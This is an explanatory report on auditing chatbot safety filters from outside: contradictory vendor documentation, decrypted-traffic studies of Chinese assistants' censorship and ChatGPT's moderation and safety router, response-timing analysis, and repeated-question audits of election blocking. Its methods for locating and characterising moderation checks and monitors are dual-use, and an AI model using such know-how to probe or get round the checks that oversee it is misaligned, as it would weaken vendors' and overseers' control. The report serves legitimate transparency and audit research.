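Precise documentation can still be wrong or contradict itself. Google gives "off" as the default threshold for gemini-2.5-flash and later models, but a code example for those models further down the same page marks "medium and above" as the default. AWS warns that once a developer tags part of a message, the guardrail skips everything else "entirely", then gives an example in which a word filter still checks the untagged text. Microsoft describes its "Low" setting as flagging content of low severity and above, which should block the most, but labels it the least restrictive. As a result, in Microsoft's example of an agent whose "Low" filter overrides its model's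 filter, the agent's filter would be stricter than the model's according to the descriptions but looser according to the labels. In all three cases, testing a message on the service would be a better guide than the documentation.

Even an accurate developer guide describes only the options that customers have. It doesn't reveal which options Microsoft chose for Copilot or Google chose for the Gemini app. Azure's guide describes two streaming modes but doesn't specify which one Copilot uses, or whether Copilot uses this filter at all. OpenAI similarly warns that its safeguards differ between Codex and the API.

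Google's settings have differed even between its own developer tools. At the time of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google had a filter for "civic integrity", a category related to elections. For models other than Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Lite version, the filter's strictest default applied only in Google AI Studio, a web page for trying out models. A developer could have seen a block there that they couldn't reproduce through the API.

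By default, the cloud platform's API currently scores a reply on both how likely it is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be. The platform's web console uses only the likelihood. Suppose a developer blocks "medium and above" in both places, and the answer about bleach gets a low likelihood and a medium severity (invented ratings). The API would block the answer because of its severity, and the console would show it. Since the model, text and nominal threshold are the same, the difference could easily look like random behaviour by the model.

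The table below compares the documented services. Blank cells, including those in the rows for the consumer apps and for Meta, xAI and Mistral, mark open questions. They aren't evidence that a company runs no checks or has published nothing about them.

| Service | Date of documentation | How a blocked prompt appears | How a blocked reply appears | Is streamed text held back? | What the customer controls |
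|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API, Interactions interface | October 2026 | Error 400: jailbreak, prohibited_content, blocklist or safety | Error 400: safety | | Five filters, off by default; core protections are fixed |
| Gemini on Google's cloud platform | Undated | blockReason in promptFeedback | finishReason, with the text removed | | Four filters on replies, off by default for recent models |
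| Google's own filter for Claude on its cloud platform | Undated | blockReason in promptFeedback; a "vertex-block-event" in streams | Google's filter doesn't check replies | No, since it doesn't check replies | |
| Microsoft's Azure filters | April 2026 (mirrored copy) | Error 400; details in prompt_filter_results | Finish reason "content_filter"; details in content_filter_results | Yes by default; in asynchronous mode a flag follows within about 1,000 characters | Thresholds and streaming mode; turning filters off needs approval |
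| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Converse API | November 2026 | Stop reason "guardrail_intervened"; inputAssessment in the trace | The same stop reason; outputAssessments in the trace | Yes by default; asynchronous mode has no stated limit | Whether to use a guardrail, what it reads, and separate actions for prompts and replies |
| Gemini app | | | | | |
| Microsoft Copilot | | | | | |
| Meta | | | | | |
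| xAI | | | | | |
| Mistral | | | | | |

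## What do network traffic and response fields reveal?

The web version of a chat assistant has no developer trace, but the browser often receives more from the server than it displays. If the student asks the bleach question and sees only an apology, the browser may also have received an error code, a list of search results or a complete answer that the page then removed. Users can record this data on their own computers, so outsiders can study blocks in consumer apps as well as in developer APIs.

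### Reading a browser's traffic

Encryption doesn't completely hide a conversation from other people on the network. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested what an eavesdropper could learn from 60,000 encrypted conversations with 10 models. Metadata, such as the size and timing of data packets, gave clues to which model was running. Rewording the prompts weakened those clues but didn't remove them. An eavesdropper can't read an error code or a hidden answer from this metadata.

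The user can see more, because the browser has to decrypt the traffic to display it. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), a study of tracking by AI browser assistants, describes a typical set-up. The researchers routed a laptop's web traffic through mitmproxy, a free program that recorded each request and response in decrypted form.

A recording of network traffic captures only what passes between the browser and the server. If the server generates an answer about bleach, then rejects and deletes it before sending any of it, the recording contains none of that text.

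### A study of five Chinese assistants

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues used decrypted traffic to work out where assistants block sensitive questions in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (NDSS security conference, February 2026). They tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, all with web search switched on.

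Chinese rules forbid generative AI services from producing content that may harm national security. Ablove and colleagues argue that trained refusals are too unreliable to satisfy rules like these, so vendors need separate filters like those Chinese messaging and search companies have used for years. They studied these separate filters and didn't count a model's own refusals as blocks.

The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to compile 80 potentially sensitive questions. They wrote each one in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, then asked every service all 240 versions five times between 9 and 16 March 2025, for a total of 1,200 tests per service. A program typed each question into the website one key at a time and saved the text that appeared on the screen. It opened a new chat for every question so that earlier ones couldn't affect the result.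 Meanwhile, the researchers decrypted and recorded the traffic.

They then compared the two records. If the traffic contained an answer but the screen showed an error message, they looked for the signal in the traffic that had caused the change. Sometimes they started with a notice on the screen and searched the traffic for its trigger.

### How the researchers located each block

In a successful conversation, the browser sent the question, the server sent search results if it had decided to search, and the reply then arrived in small pieces. Ablove and colleagues classified each block by how far this sequence had progressed. They counted it as an input block if it came before any search or reply, a search block if the search had started but no reply text had arrived, and an output block if some reply text had arrived.

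| Service | Input block | Search block | Output block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Error 400, labelled "input" | None found | Error labelled "output" after reply text |
| DeepSeek | Content-filter reason in place of a reply | The same reason straight after the search results | The same reason after reply text |
| Kimi | Content-filter error in place of a reply | A command to remove the search results, then the same error | The same error after reply text |
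| Doubao | Pop-up notice, with a stock apology as the whole reply | None found | Pop-up notice, with the apology after most of a reply |
| Baidu-Chat | Pop-up notice, with no search or reply | The stream ends before any results, or a refusal arrives in one piece after them | The full reply arrives, but the page shows only part of it |

Only Qwen's errors identify the filtering stage. DeepSeek and Kimi send the same filter reason at every stage, so the researchers had to infer the stage from the reason's position in the stream. On screen, DeepSeek's input blocks look like ordinary refusals, with no warning or pop-up, but the reason sent in the traffic distinguishes them. A reply that the model finishes, including a refusal, normally ends with "stop", while a blocked reply ends with "content_filter".

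Doubao and Baidu-Chat send no explicit error, so the researchers combined several clues. They counted a Doubao response as an input block only if a pop-up notice suggested changing the subject and the stock sentence "Sorry, I can't answer your question" arrived all at once. They also checked a separate message list, where Doubao's server provides a shortened copy of each reply, and found only the stock sentence there.

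These classifications are less certain than those for Qwen. In some of Doubao's apparent input blocks, the words "Completed thinking" arrived before the apology. They may be an automatic status message from the server, or the model may have started reasoning before the block.

The researchers had to rely most on inference to identify Baidu-Chat's output blocks, because the reply arrived normally but the page displayed less of it, sometimes only a word or two. They ruled out a slow browser as the cause because particular questions kept producing the same result. In an example from Ablove and colleagues' slides, the page showed 28 words of an answer about the Cultural Revolution, while the traffic contained about 250.

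Doubao's server also sent an internal code in a field called "inner_risk_process_type", with values from 0 to 13, and every block had the value 1, 5, 6 or 13. This supports the idea that ByteDance's system had classified those conversations as risky, but outsiders can only guess what each number means.

### An answer that reached the browser and disappeared

One of the questions was "Who is the leader of China?" In one test on Qwen, the events went as follows:

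1. The browser sent the question, and the server accepted it.
2. The server streamed a complete reply of two sentences, which named Xi Jinping as China's leader and president and mentioned his position in the Communist Party.
3. The server sent an error with the code "data-inspection-failed" and the stage "output".
4. The page showed an error message in place of the reply.

The message began with a line about a problem connecting to the model, then warned that "output text data may contain inappropriate content". A user who read only the first line might have blamed the internet connection.

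The recording shows that the model ran and answered the question, which rules out both a trained refusal and an input check that stopped the model from starting. The answer had also left Alibaba's server, so the block depended on the page to hide text that the user's computer already had. Users can sometimes see such text briefly before it vanishes.

A slow input check could still have caused the block, but Qwen's "output" label makes that unlikely. DeepSeek's handling of the same question also points to an output check. It blocked the reply in at least four of the five runs in each language, and Ablove and colleagues attribute the blocks to the name "Xi Jinping", which almost any correct answer would include.

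The amount of text that leaked depended on the service. Blocked replies from DeepSeek and Qwen were, on average, nearly as long as successful ones, while Kimi's were noticeably shorter. When DeepSeek, Kimi or Baidu-Chat blocked a conversation after searching, the browser had already received all the search results. Kimi returned the most links, an average of 27 per question.

### What the five services blocked

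All five services blocked some conversations at the input stage and some at the output stage. The proportions varied widely.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Share of blocks before any reply text arrived | Share of blocks at output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| Kimi | 117 | 47.1% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| Qwen | 62 | 74% | 26% |
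| Doubao | 14 | 88.7% | 11.3% |

Baidu-Chat is counted among the services that block input because of only one case out of 504 blocks. It stopped another 38 conversations after announcing a search but before sending any results. Ablove and colleagues treat these as similar to input blocks because Baidu-Chat uses the question itself as its search query.

Input blocks were very consistent. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input stage, it did so in all five runs. All four blocked questions in both forms of Chinese about Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the meaning of "May 35th", a coded reference to 4 June, the date of the crackdown. Output blocks were much less regular. Of 349 output-blocked questions, only 29 met an output block in all five runs. (The 349 must count some questions more than once, since there were only 240.)

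This difference fits the two kinds of check. A fixed input filter gives the same result on every run because it scores the same text, but an output filter scores a new reply each time, so its result can vary. If an output filter blocks 60% of the replies to a question (an invented figure), the chance that it blocks all five replies in five runs is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and the chance that it blocks at least one is about 99%.

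"Input block" here means that the server sent no search results or reply text, but a server that wrote a full answer and withheld it would produce the same traffic. An output filter checking a fresh reply each time would probably let some replies through, so five blocks out of five favour an input check. However, a question that always draws a forbidden answer would give the same result.

Some of the paper's counts are wrong. Its text gives DeepSeek 143 input blocks, but 143 is 62.2% of DeepSeek's 230 blocks, the share the paper assigns to output. The paper also attributes Baidu-Chat's 396 output blocks to 82 questions, but only 13 questions triggered an output block in every run, so 82 questions could have produced at most 341. These errors don't change the overall pattern, and the researchers have published the recorded traffic and screen text, so others can recount.

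The traffic also contained refusals that the models had written themselves. DeepSeek, for example, sent the same two-sentence apology 36 times as a normal, completed reply. Questions that drew such refusals did so in an average of three runs out of five. Subtler shaping of answers left no signal in the decrypted traffic, which can locate a filter but can't show why a model gave one account rather than another. When asked in Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed, one of Qwen's five answers described a routine personnel change. The other four cited the official announcement and reports of an affair.

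The researchers ran the main tests from the United States. Smaller tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 found the same kinds of block, but none of these tests show what users in mainland China see. The questions were political and chosen to trigger censorship, so the results don't show how these services would treat a question about bleach.

### Later checks on Qwen and DeepSeek

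Other researchers have since observed parts of the same pattern through developer APIs. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, Qwen3 Max returned error 400 for sensitive prompts. Qwen's input blocks had returned the same code in March 2025, on an older model. The paper's interpretation is that a server-side filter rejected the prompts before the model ran. However, this is weaker evidence than an error labelled "input", because 400 is a general code for a rejected request and the prompts went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many vendors.

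*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek returned an error code when prompted in Chinese. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained a string such as "content_filter" or "Content Exists Risk", or a phrase typical of a written refusal. Their totals therefore don't separate blocks by a filter from refusals written by the model.

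*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's visible reasoning with its final answers to sensitive prompts, to find material that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. This can reveal suppression even when no filter is triggered, but the model itself omits the material as it writes, so the omission isn't evidence of an output check.

None of these studies repeats the comparison between network traffic and what appears on screen for all five services. Ablove and colleagues warn that the leaks may not last, and that every service they examined had changed since January 2025. If a vendor started withholding replies until a check finished, the leaked answers would disappear from the traffic even though the output filter was still running.

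### What users have found in ChatGPT's traffic

The evidence on Western assistants is thinner and comes partly from hobbyists. In 2023, ChatGPT's web page openly sent text to a moderation service. tercmd (2023), in *Everything ChatGPT*, recorded what happened after a user typed "What is ChatGPT?":

1. The browser requested a reply, which arrived as a stream.
2. It sent the user's question to a moderation address.
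3. It requested a title for the conversation.
4. It sent a second moderation request, which included the reply.

Both moderation responses had separate "flagged" and "blocked" fields, which suggests that OpenAI could flag text without blocking it. The record is good evidence that ChatGPT moderated both inputs and outputs at the time. It doesn't show that either check had to finish before the user saw the reply, because both came after the request for the reply. Other checks could also have run on OpenAI's server without appearing in the browser.

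This record is consistent with OpenAI's current statement that it runs an internal moderation tool on prompts and completions. But tercmd last updated the project in August 2023, so it can't show how ChatGPT works now.

In a second case, users noticed in September 2025 that the data behind some ChatGPT replies named a model they hadn't selected. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges. In the exchanges that were rerouted to another model, the "model_slug" field contained "gpt-5-chat-safety", and another field recorded an automatic switch. The Decoder reported that users had also found a second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to handle prompts about potentially illegal subjects.

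OpenAI soon confirmed the main point in a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, which Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley said OpenAI was testing a safety router for sensitive and emotional topics, that it worked message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The response field had therefore revealed a mechanism that the screen didn't show. A router has to choose a model before that model can write, so it bases its decision on the input, though it doesn't block anything.

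Lex's explanation of what triggered the router is much less well supported. Lex mainly compared two requests to condense a reply. ChatGPT rerouted the one that also praised the assistant and called it by a pet name, and Lex concluded that the router targets emotional attachment to the assistant. A single pair of messages can't establish that, especially since the earlier conversation may also have affected the routing decision.

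*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of the code of Microsoft Copilot's web page, which suggested that a separate layer was blocking answers about elections. Two other studies recorded chat traffic to look for leaks of personal data rather than moderation. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) documents data that Mistral's and Character.ai's websites send to other companies. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) used a modified browser that logs which script reads which part of a page. A similar tool could probably identify the script that removes a blocked answer.

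### How much a vendor's own field proves

In the Qwen example, the "output" label and the leaked answer support each other. The answer is the stronger evidence, because a server can't send text it hasn't generated or stored. The label is Alibaba's report of what its system did. When a block arrives without reply text, an outsider often has only such a report.

Anthropic's usage record, which lists every attempt, matters most when fallback is on and streaming is off. Suppose Fable 5.1 writes 60 tokens about bleach before a classifier stops it, and Opus 5 then writes a 264-token answer (invented figures). The response omits Fable's text and begins with the marker for the switch, as it would if Fable had written nothing. The main token count includes Opus's 264 tokens but not Fable's 60, which appear only in the usage record. A developer who saves just the answer and the main count would wrongly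 conclude that the classifier stopped Fable before it wrote anything.

When a streamed response is blocked partway through, its first event still lists Fable as the model, and Opus appears only later. Software that reads only the first event would therefore attribute the whole answer to Fable.

Anthropic bills customers according to the record of attempts, so a customer could compare that record with an invoice. Since both come from Anthropic, a match would show that its records are consistent but wouldn't independently confirm when the classifier acted. Anthropic has little obvious reason to falsify these fields, which paying developers depend on. Mistakes and ambiguous labels are more likely than falsification.

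OpenAI's documentation contained one such mistake. OpenAI can return moderation scores for the input and the output with a reply, but a developer in the *New feature* thread found the scores in a different part of the response from the one documented. An auditor whose software checked only the documented place would have found no scores and might have concluded that OpenAI hadn't scored the text.

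Even accurate API fields may not describe the chat app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour of chat interfaces with the controls in vendors' APIs. It concludes that neither API tests nor app tests give an auditable view of the steps between the model and the user, such as routing and post-processing. Decrypted web traffic does come from the app, but the server sends it only after most of those steps.

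## What can response times prove?

Suppose the student asks the bleach question and sees only a notice. The traffic contains no reply text and no field showing the stage at which the block happened. An input check may have stopped the question before the model wrote anything, or the model may have written a full answer that an output check blocked before the server sent any of it. The second case should take longer because the server has to generate the answer first.

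In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) inferred from response times that Bing Chat and Bard analysed replies while generating them, but cautioned that the real design might differ.

### A simple model of the delay

*Mind the Delay* (2026), a proposal for sharing requests among several models, estimates the time to first token as the wait in the server's queue plus the time the model takes to read the prompt. Writing the rest of the reply takes further time for every token. If the queue is empty, the two kinds of block should take roughly this long:

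input block = network + input check

buffered block = network + reading + (tokens ÷ speed) + output check

In an invented example, the network adds 0.1 seconds, and the model reads the prompt in 0.3 seconds and writes a 200-token answer at 50 tokens a second. The input check takes 0.15 seconds and the output check takes 0.1 seconds.

input block = 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 seconds

buffered block = 0.1 + 0.3 + (200 ÷ 50) + 0.1 = 4.5 seconds

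Writing the answer takes four of the 4.5 seconds, so the comparison depends mainly on how much the model writes. Measurements support this part of the timing model. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) reports tests from July 2025 that kept the questions fixed and varied reply length from 64 to 1,024 tokens, using models served by OpenAI, Google and Together AI. Longer replies tended to take longer, with some variation.

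The gap shrinks if the server checks the reply in batches. If an output check blocks the first 20 tokens, the student waits 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9 seconds. The wait is the same if the model writes only a 20-token reply. So a fast block is good evidence against a long hidden answer, but weaker evidence against an output check.

### What ordinary replies show

An auditor can learn something about buffering without triggering a block. With the same invented figures, a streamed answer to the wine-stain question starts after about 0.4 seconds and arrives at a steady 50 tokens a second until about 4.4 seconds. If the server holds the whole answer for a check, all 200 tokens arrive at once after 4.5 seconds.

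To see this, the auditor has to record when each piece arrives. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open models, measures the time to first token, from sending the request to receiving the first output token. In the example, that is about a tenth of the total time for the streamed answer and nearly all of it for the buffered one.

If a reply arrives in a steady stream, the server didn't hold that whole reply for a final check. It may still have checked smaller pieces. *SentGuard*, a research system by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), releases text one checked sentence at a time, so the reply would arrive in small bursts.

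Checks on single tokens are harder to notice. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each token before releasing it. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 512-token reply, the check increased the time to first token from 103.6 to 127.1 milliseconds and the time per token from 18.7 to 21.0 milliseconds. The whole reply would take about 1.2 seconds longer, but it would still arrive steadily. Wei and colleagues could detect the slowdown because they could run the same model without the check, which a ChatGPT or Claude user can't do.

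A reply that arrives all at once is also ambiguous, because any reply that isn't streamed arrives that way. A steady stream to one customer doesn't rule out measures such as OpenAI's delayed streaming for users under suspicion.

### How much delay a check adds

A classifier that only has to produce a label can be very fast. The guardrail in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) runs on every request and response, with a median time of 19 to 25 milliseconds per call. About 90% of calls finished within 61 milliseconds. Its developers aimed for less than 100 milliseconds so that users wouldn't notice the check. *Protect* (2025) reports medians of 65 milliseconds for text and 107 for images. These are the developers' own figures, and those from *Persona Guardrail* exclude network and application delays.

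Checks that run alongside the model may add no delay. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a classifier that scores one token while the model writes the next, so it slows the reply only if it takes longer per token than the model does. The classifier takes 22 to 24 milliseconds per token, and a model that writes 40 tokens a second takes 25, so the check would not affect the response time. Kavumba and Wataoka measured decision times of 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, compared with 9.8 milliseconds per token for a small open model.

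Yu and colleagues compared three ways of running the same classifier. They replayed recorded replies, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and assumed each check took 36 milliseconds.

| How the checks run | Number of checks | Added delay at 20 to 160 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after the full reply | 1 | 36 milliseconds |
| After each piece, with the model paused | 16 | 576 milliseconds |
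| After each piece, while the model writes the next | 16 | 36 milliseconds |

The first and third designs add the same total delay, even though the first waits for the whole reply and the third checks it throughout. At 320 tokens a second, the third design's checks began to fall behind the model, and the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. These results come from a simulation that leaves out the network and any competition for the server.

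Other checks are slow enough that an input block can arrive later than an output block. Hu and colleagues found that calls to Microsoft's Azure filter took 1.07 to 2.22 seconds on average, mostly because of the network. A different filter, run on their own hardware, averaged 0.008 seconds per prompt and 0.012 per reply when it processed texts in batches. An input block that depends on a two-second call to a remote filter would arrive after the 0.9-second output block in the earlier example.

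A check that relies on a full language model can take even longer. When Hu and colleagues had a language model sort flagged replies before rewriting them, the sorting took about 13 seconds on average, while probes took 0.056 seconds. That sorting isn't a moderation check, but OpenAI uses a reasoning model as the second level of its monitor. Such a model could plausibly need several seconds to judge a prompt. If an input check took five seconds, the student would wait 5.1 seconds for the block, longer than for the buffered block in the example.

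### What else changes the delay

Other customers' traffic affects response times because servers process requests in batches. In tests reported in *Late but Valuable* (2026), the time per token rose from 27–30 milliseconds to 42–70 milliseconds as the load grew. At those speeds, a 200-token answer would take about 6 seconds on a quiet server and up to 14 seconds on a busy one. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* found less variation when a customer rented dedicated capacity, but users of a consumer app can't choose that.

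Many current models also write private reasoning before they answer. If a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second, the student waits ten seconds for the first visible word, even if no check causes a delay. The visible answer should then stream steadily, which helps to distinguish reasoning from a buffered answer. If a block message appears after ten seconds, the student can't tell from the delay whether a check stopped the reasoning or rejected a finished answer.

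Caching has the opposite effect. A server that has recently processed a prompt may save that work and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same text. In the example, this could remove most of the 0.3 seconds of reading, but none of the four seconds of writing. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that some systems also reuse a stored reply for a similar prompt. A repeated question could then produce a full answer almost immediately.

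Even a normal answer may include the time taken by a block, as it does when Anthropic's API falls back to another model.

Vendors can also change the timings on purpose. Gu and colleagues suggest that a vendor could slow cached replies until they look like uncached ones. *Mirage* (2026) proposes disguising the timings only after somebody sends a burst of different prompts with the same opening. An auditor who sent many small variations on one question could easily set off that defence, and would then measure delays that ordinary users never experience. Both proposals concern caching, but a vendor could just as easily make every safety block take the same time.

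### Which explanations a timing can rule out

| Observation | What it rules out | What it only favours |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary reply streams steadily | Holding that whole reply for a final check | |
| An ordinary reply arrives in one burst | | Buffering for a check; a non-streaming connection looks the same |
| A block arrives much sooner than the model could write a normal answer | A newly written answer of normal length | An input check; an output check may have stopped the model early |
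| A block takes as long as a normal answer | | A buffered output check; a slow input check looks the same |
| A block arrives after some text | An input check that stopped the model from starting | An output check |
| Two sets of timings show no clear difference | | |

The conclusion in the third row depends on the model's speed. If the auditor has only seen the model write 50 tokens a second, a faster server or a smaller fallback model could make that conclusion wrong. But no plausible change in speed would fit 200 tokens into the example's 0.25 seconds, which would require at least 800 tokens a second even if everything else took no time.

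A fast block is more informative than a slow one. The model needs some minimum time to write an answer, so a very fast block rules out the possibility that it wrote a long answer first. A slow block rules out very little, because there is no maximum time for an input check.

### How a timing audit works

Response times vary so much that a single measurement proves little. Gu and colleagues sent one prompt 25 times in a row to an OpenAI model that converts text into lists of numbers. The fastest response took 32 milliseconds on OpenAI's server, and the slowest took 280.

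Their study is the most useful published model for a timing audit, although it tested for caching and not for moderation. In September and October 2024, they audited 17 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They compared two conditions:

1. To produce a cache hit, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times. They then timed the same prompt again, or another with the same opening.
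2. To produce a cache miss, they timed a new prompt of 5,000 random letters.

The researchers collected 250 timings for each condition and limited every reply to one token, so that the total time was also the time to first token. They mixed the two conditions in random order because, if they had measured all the cache hits on a quiet morning and all the misses on a busy afternoon, delays from ordinary queueing could have looked like evidence of caching.

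They then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of timings in full, not just their averages. For each delay, the test calculates the share of responses in each set that had arrived by then. The largest gap between the two shares is the test statistic, D. If 90% of hits but only 40% of misses arrived within 0.3 seconds (invented figures), D would be at least 0.5.

The test starts from the assumption that caching makes no difference, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the expected direction. That probability is the p-value. For n timings in each condition, a standard approximation is:

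p ≈ e^(−n × D²)

Gu and colleagues reported caching only if p was below 10⁻⁸. That threshold requires a gap of about 0.27 with 250 timings in each condition and about 0.9 with only 20, so a small audit could detect only a very large difference.

The threshold sets the false-positive rate, which is the chance of reporting caching where there is none. With the common threshold of 5%, if none of 17 audited providers cached anything, the audit would still have a 58% chance of wrongly accusing at least one. Each extra test of the same provider adds a chance of error, so Gu and colleagues also divided the threshold by the number of tests, which is called a Bonferroni correction. They divided by three when they tried three numbers of repeats, and again by two when they used both their own clock and the server's.

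### What the caching audit found and missed

Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. Two of the results could be compared with the vendors' documentation. For Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the timings indicated that users in the same organisation shared a cache but different organisations did not, as Anthropic and OpenAI had documented.

DeepSeek's API reports how many tokens came from the cache, so Gu and colleagues knew they had produced cache hits, but the timings showed no significant difference between hits and misses. If they had relied on timings alone, they might have concluded that DeepSeek didn't cache prompts. An audit that finds no delay from moderation could similarly miss moderation that is taking place.

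Individual timings can be unreliable even when the p-value is very small. When two users in the same organisation sent prompts to Claude 3 Haiku, the p-value was 1.7 × 10⁻³¹, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But when Gu and colleagues used individual timings to identify cache hits, their average precision was 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Similarly, a moderation audit might establish that a service usually blocks messages before writing an answer, without showing what happened to one student's question.

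The timings also distinguished hits from misses fairly well only for longer prompts, of about 1,000 tokens or more. For very short prompts, they did no better than guessing. The bleach question is only a sentence long, so an audit that depended on its reading time would probably fail. The time needed to write a 200-token answer is a much larger signal.

Results like these also go out of date. Gu and colleagues told the providers what they had found, and at least five providers made changes before the paper appeared.

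### Applying the method to moderation

Delays are harder to interpret in a moderation audit than in the caching audit. The caching audit's hits and misses were all strings of random letters, and the only relevant difference was whether the service had seen the text before. In a moderation audit, blocked and allowed messages always differ in content, and the content could affect the delay for reasons unrelated to the filter.

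The company behind the algebra tutor could reduce this problem using its own logs, without writing any harmful messages. It could collect harmless questions that a classifier had wrongly blocked, and pair each with a question of similar length and subject that received a normal answer. It would then send both kinds in random order over several days, from the same account with the same settings. A vendor that tracks repeated flags might treat the account more strictly, so the company should get the vendor's agreement before running the test.

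If the vendor supplies a test input that always triggers a refusal, the company could use that too. But the server might recognise the test input without running the classifier, in which case the delay wouldn't show how long the server takes to check a real question.

In an invented example, 245 of the 250 blocks arrive within 0.4 seconds, and none of the 250 normal answers finishes in less than 3 seconds. D is at least 0.98, so chance can't explain the difference. The company can conclude that the server didn't write normal-length answers before those fast blocks. But the company still can't tell whether an input check blocked the requests or an output check stopped the model after a few tokens.

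To narrow this down, the company could stream the normal answers and record when each first token arrives. If the blocks take about 0.25 seconds and no first token arrives before 0.4 seconds, an output check is an unlikely explanation, because the model would hardly have had time to write anything to check. The timing would not show whether the model had started reading the question while the input check ran, since the delay would be about 0.25 seconds either way.

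## What can repeated questions show?

When a block has no label and its timing fits two explanations, an outsider can still repeat the question. In a behavioural audit, the auditor sends a fixed set of questions many times, changes one condition (the language, interface, date or account), and records how often the service declines and what wording it uses.

Suppose an auditor sends the bleach question 50 times in English and 50 times in Polish, each time in a new chat, and gets 2 refusals in English and 40 in Polish (invented figures). Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, so the system must treat the two languages differently. But the counts don't show whether a filter handles Polish badly or the model learned to refuse more often in Polish. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, had the same problem when it questioned chatbots in 2026. According to Fortune (2026),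 the board couldn't determine why they answered as they did, but suggested biases in the training data or companies' concern about liability as possible reasons.

### Does identical wording prove a fixed block?

A model draws each reply at random, so its refusals usually vary a little between runs, while a programmer's template stays the same. If all 40 Polish refusals match character for character, a fixed template is the most natural explanation.

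A filter can give the same refusal each time a question is repeated, but a model can also learn a stock refusal, as DeepSeek's did, and a server might reuse a stored answer. Varied wording doesn't rule out a filter, since a classifier can pass the request to a fallback model that writes a new refusal each time.

How often the block recurs is a separate clue, but a few repeats establish very little. If a service blocks a question in all of n runs, the data fit (at the usual 95% level) any blocking probability above:

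0.05^(1/n)

If a service blocks the same question every time an auditor asks it, the auditor can calculate a lower limit on how often the service blocks that question. At 95% confidence, and if the runs are independent, the limit is 22% after two runs, 55% after five and 86% after 20. The auditor needs 59 blocks in 59 runs to show that the service blocks the question at least 95% of the time.

### Election questions on Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT

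AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, ran a large behavioural audit of consumer chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, a book chapter from September 2025, explains the approach, and *Chatbots*, by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, describes the tests in more detail.

The chapter uses "active moderation" to mean an extra layer on top of the model that denies the user a response, and "passive moderation" to mean changing the model itself by training it further on selected data. Blocks by a moderation classifier are therefore active moderation, and trained refusals are passive. Instructions in a system prompt don't fit neatly into either category. The researchers set out to measure only active moderation.

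Blocked questions were easy to recognise on Copilot. They always produced the same sentence, which began "Looks like I can't respond to this topic" and pointed to Bing's search results. The web page's code also labelled this message "meta-disclaimer", while ordinary answers appeared in a different kind of text block. The label is better evidence of blocking than the wording, because a refusal written by the model itself would normally be displayed like any other answer.

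Romano and colleagues wrote 50 questions about the European Parliament election and 50 about the US election, of the kind that ordinary citizens might ask. They translated them so that they had each question in ten languages. On 17 and 18 July 2024, a program sent every version to Copilot twice from Dutch internet addresses, for a total of 2,000 queries. Copilot blocked 502 of the 1,000 queries about the European election and 542 of the 1,000 about the American one. The rates for six of the languages show how much the average conceals:

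| Language | European election | US election |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| Romanian | 20–30% | 64% |
| German | 28% | 20% |
| Greek | 20–30% | 20% |

(The later chapter gives 93% for English questions about the European election.)

Each percentage is based on 50 different questions. Two runs of the same question are likely to agree, so they add less information than two separate questions would. With 50 questions, the German figure of 28% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is far too small to explain the gap between German and English. But the overall difference between the two elections wasn't statistically significant.

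The researchers also typed 20 of the questions into the free web versions of Gemini and ChatGPT, in five languages. Gemini blocked 98 of the 100 prompts. ChatGPT blocked none in this way, although it occasionally said it lacked the information. Romano and colleagues compare Gemini's 98% with 50% for Copilot "on the same English prompts", but the 50% is Copilot's average over ten languages. Copilot's block rate in English alone was much closer to Gemini's.

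A higher rate isn't necessarily better for users. The list included questions a chatbot could answer usefully, such as how often European Parliament elections take place. But ChatGPT wrongly told the researchers that no EU country makes voting in these elections compulsory.

### Was Copilot checking the question or the answer?

In a further, counterfactual test, the researchers changed only the name of the election in each question, replacing "EU", for example, with "European Union". The choice of term changed Copilot's block rate by up to 19 percentage points for the European election and 14 for the American one.

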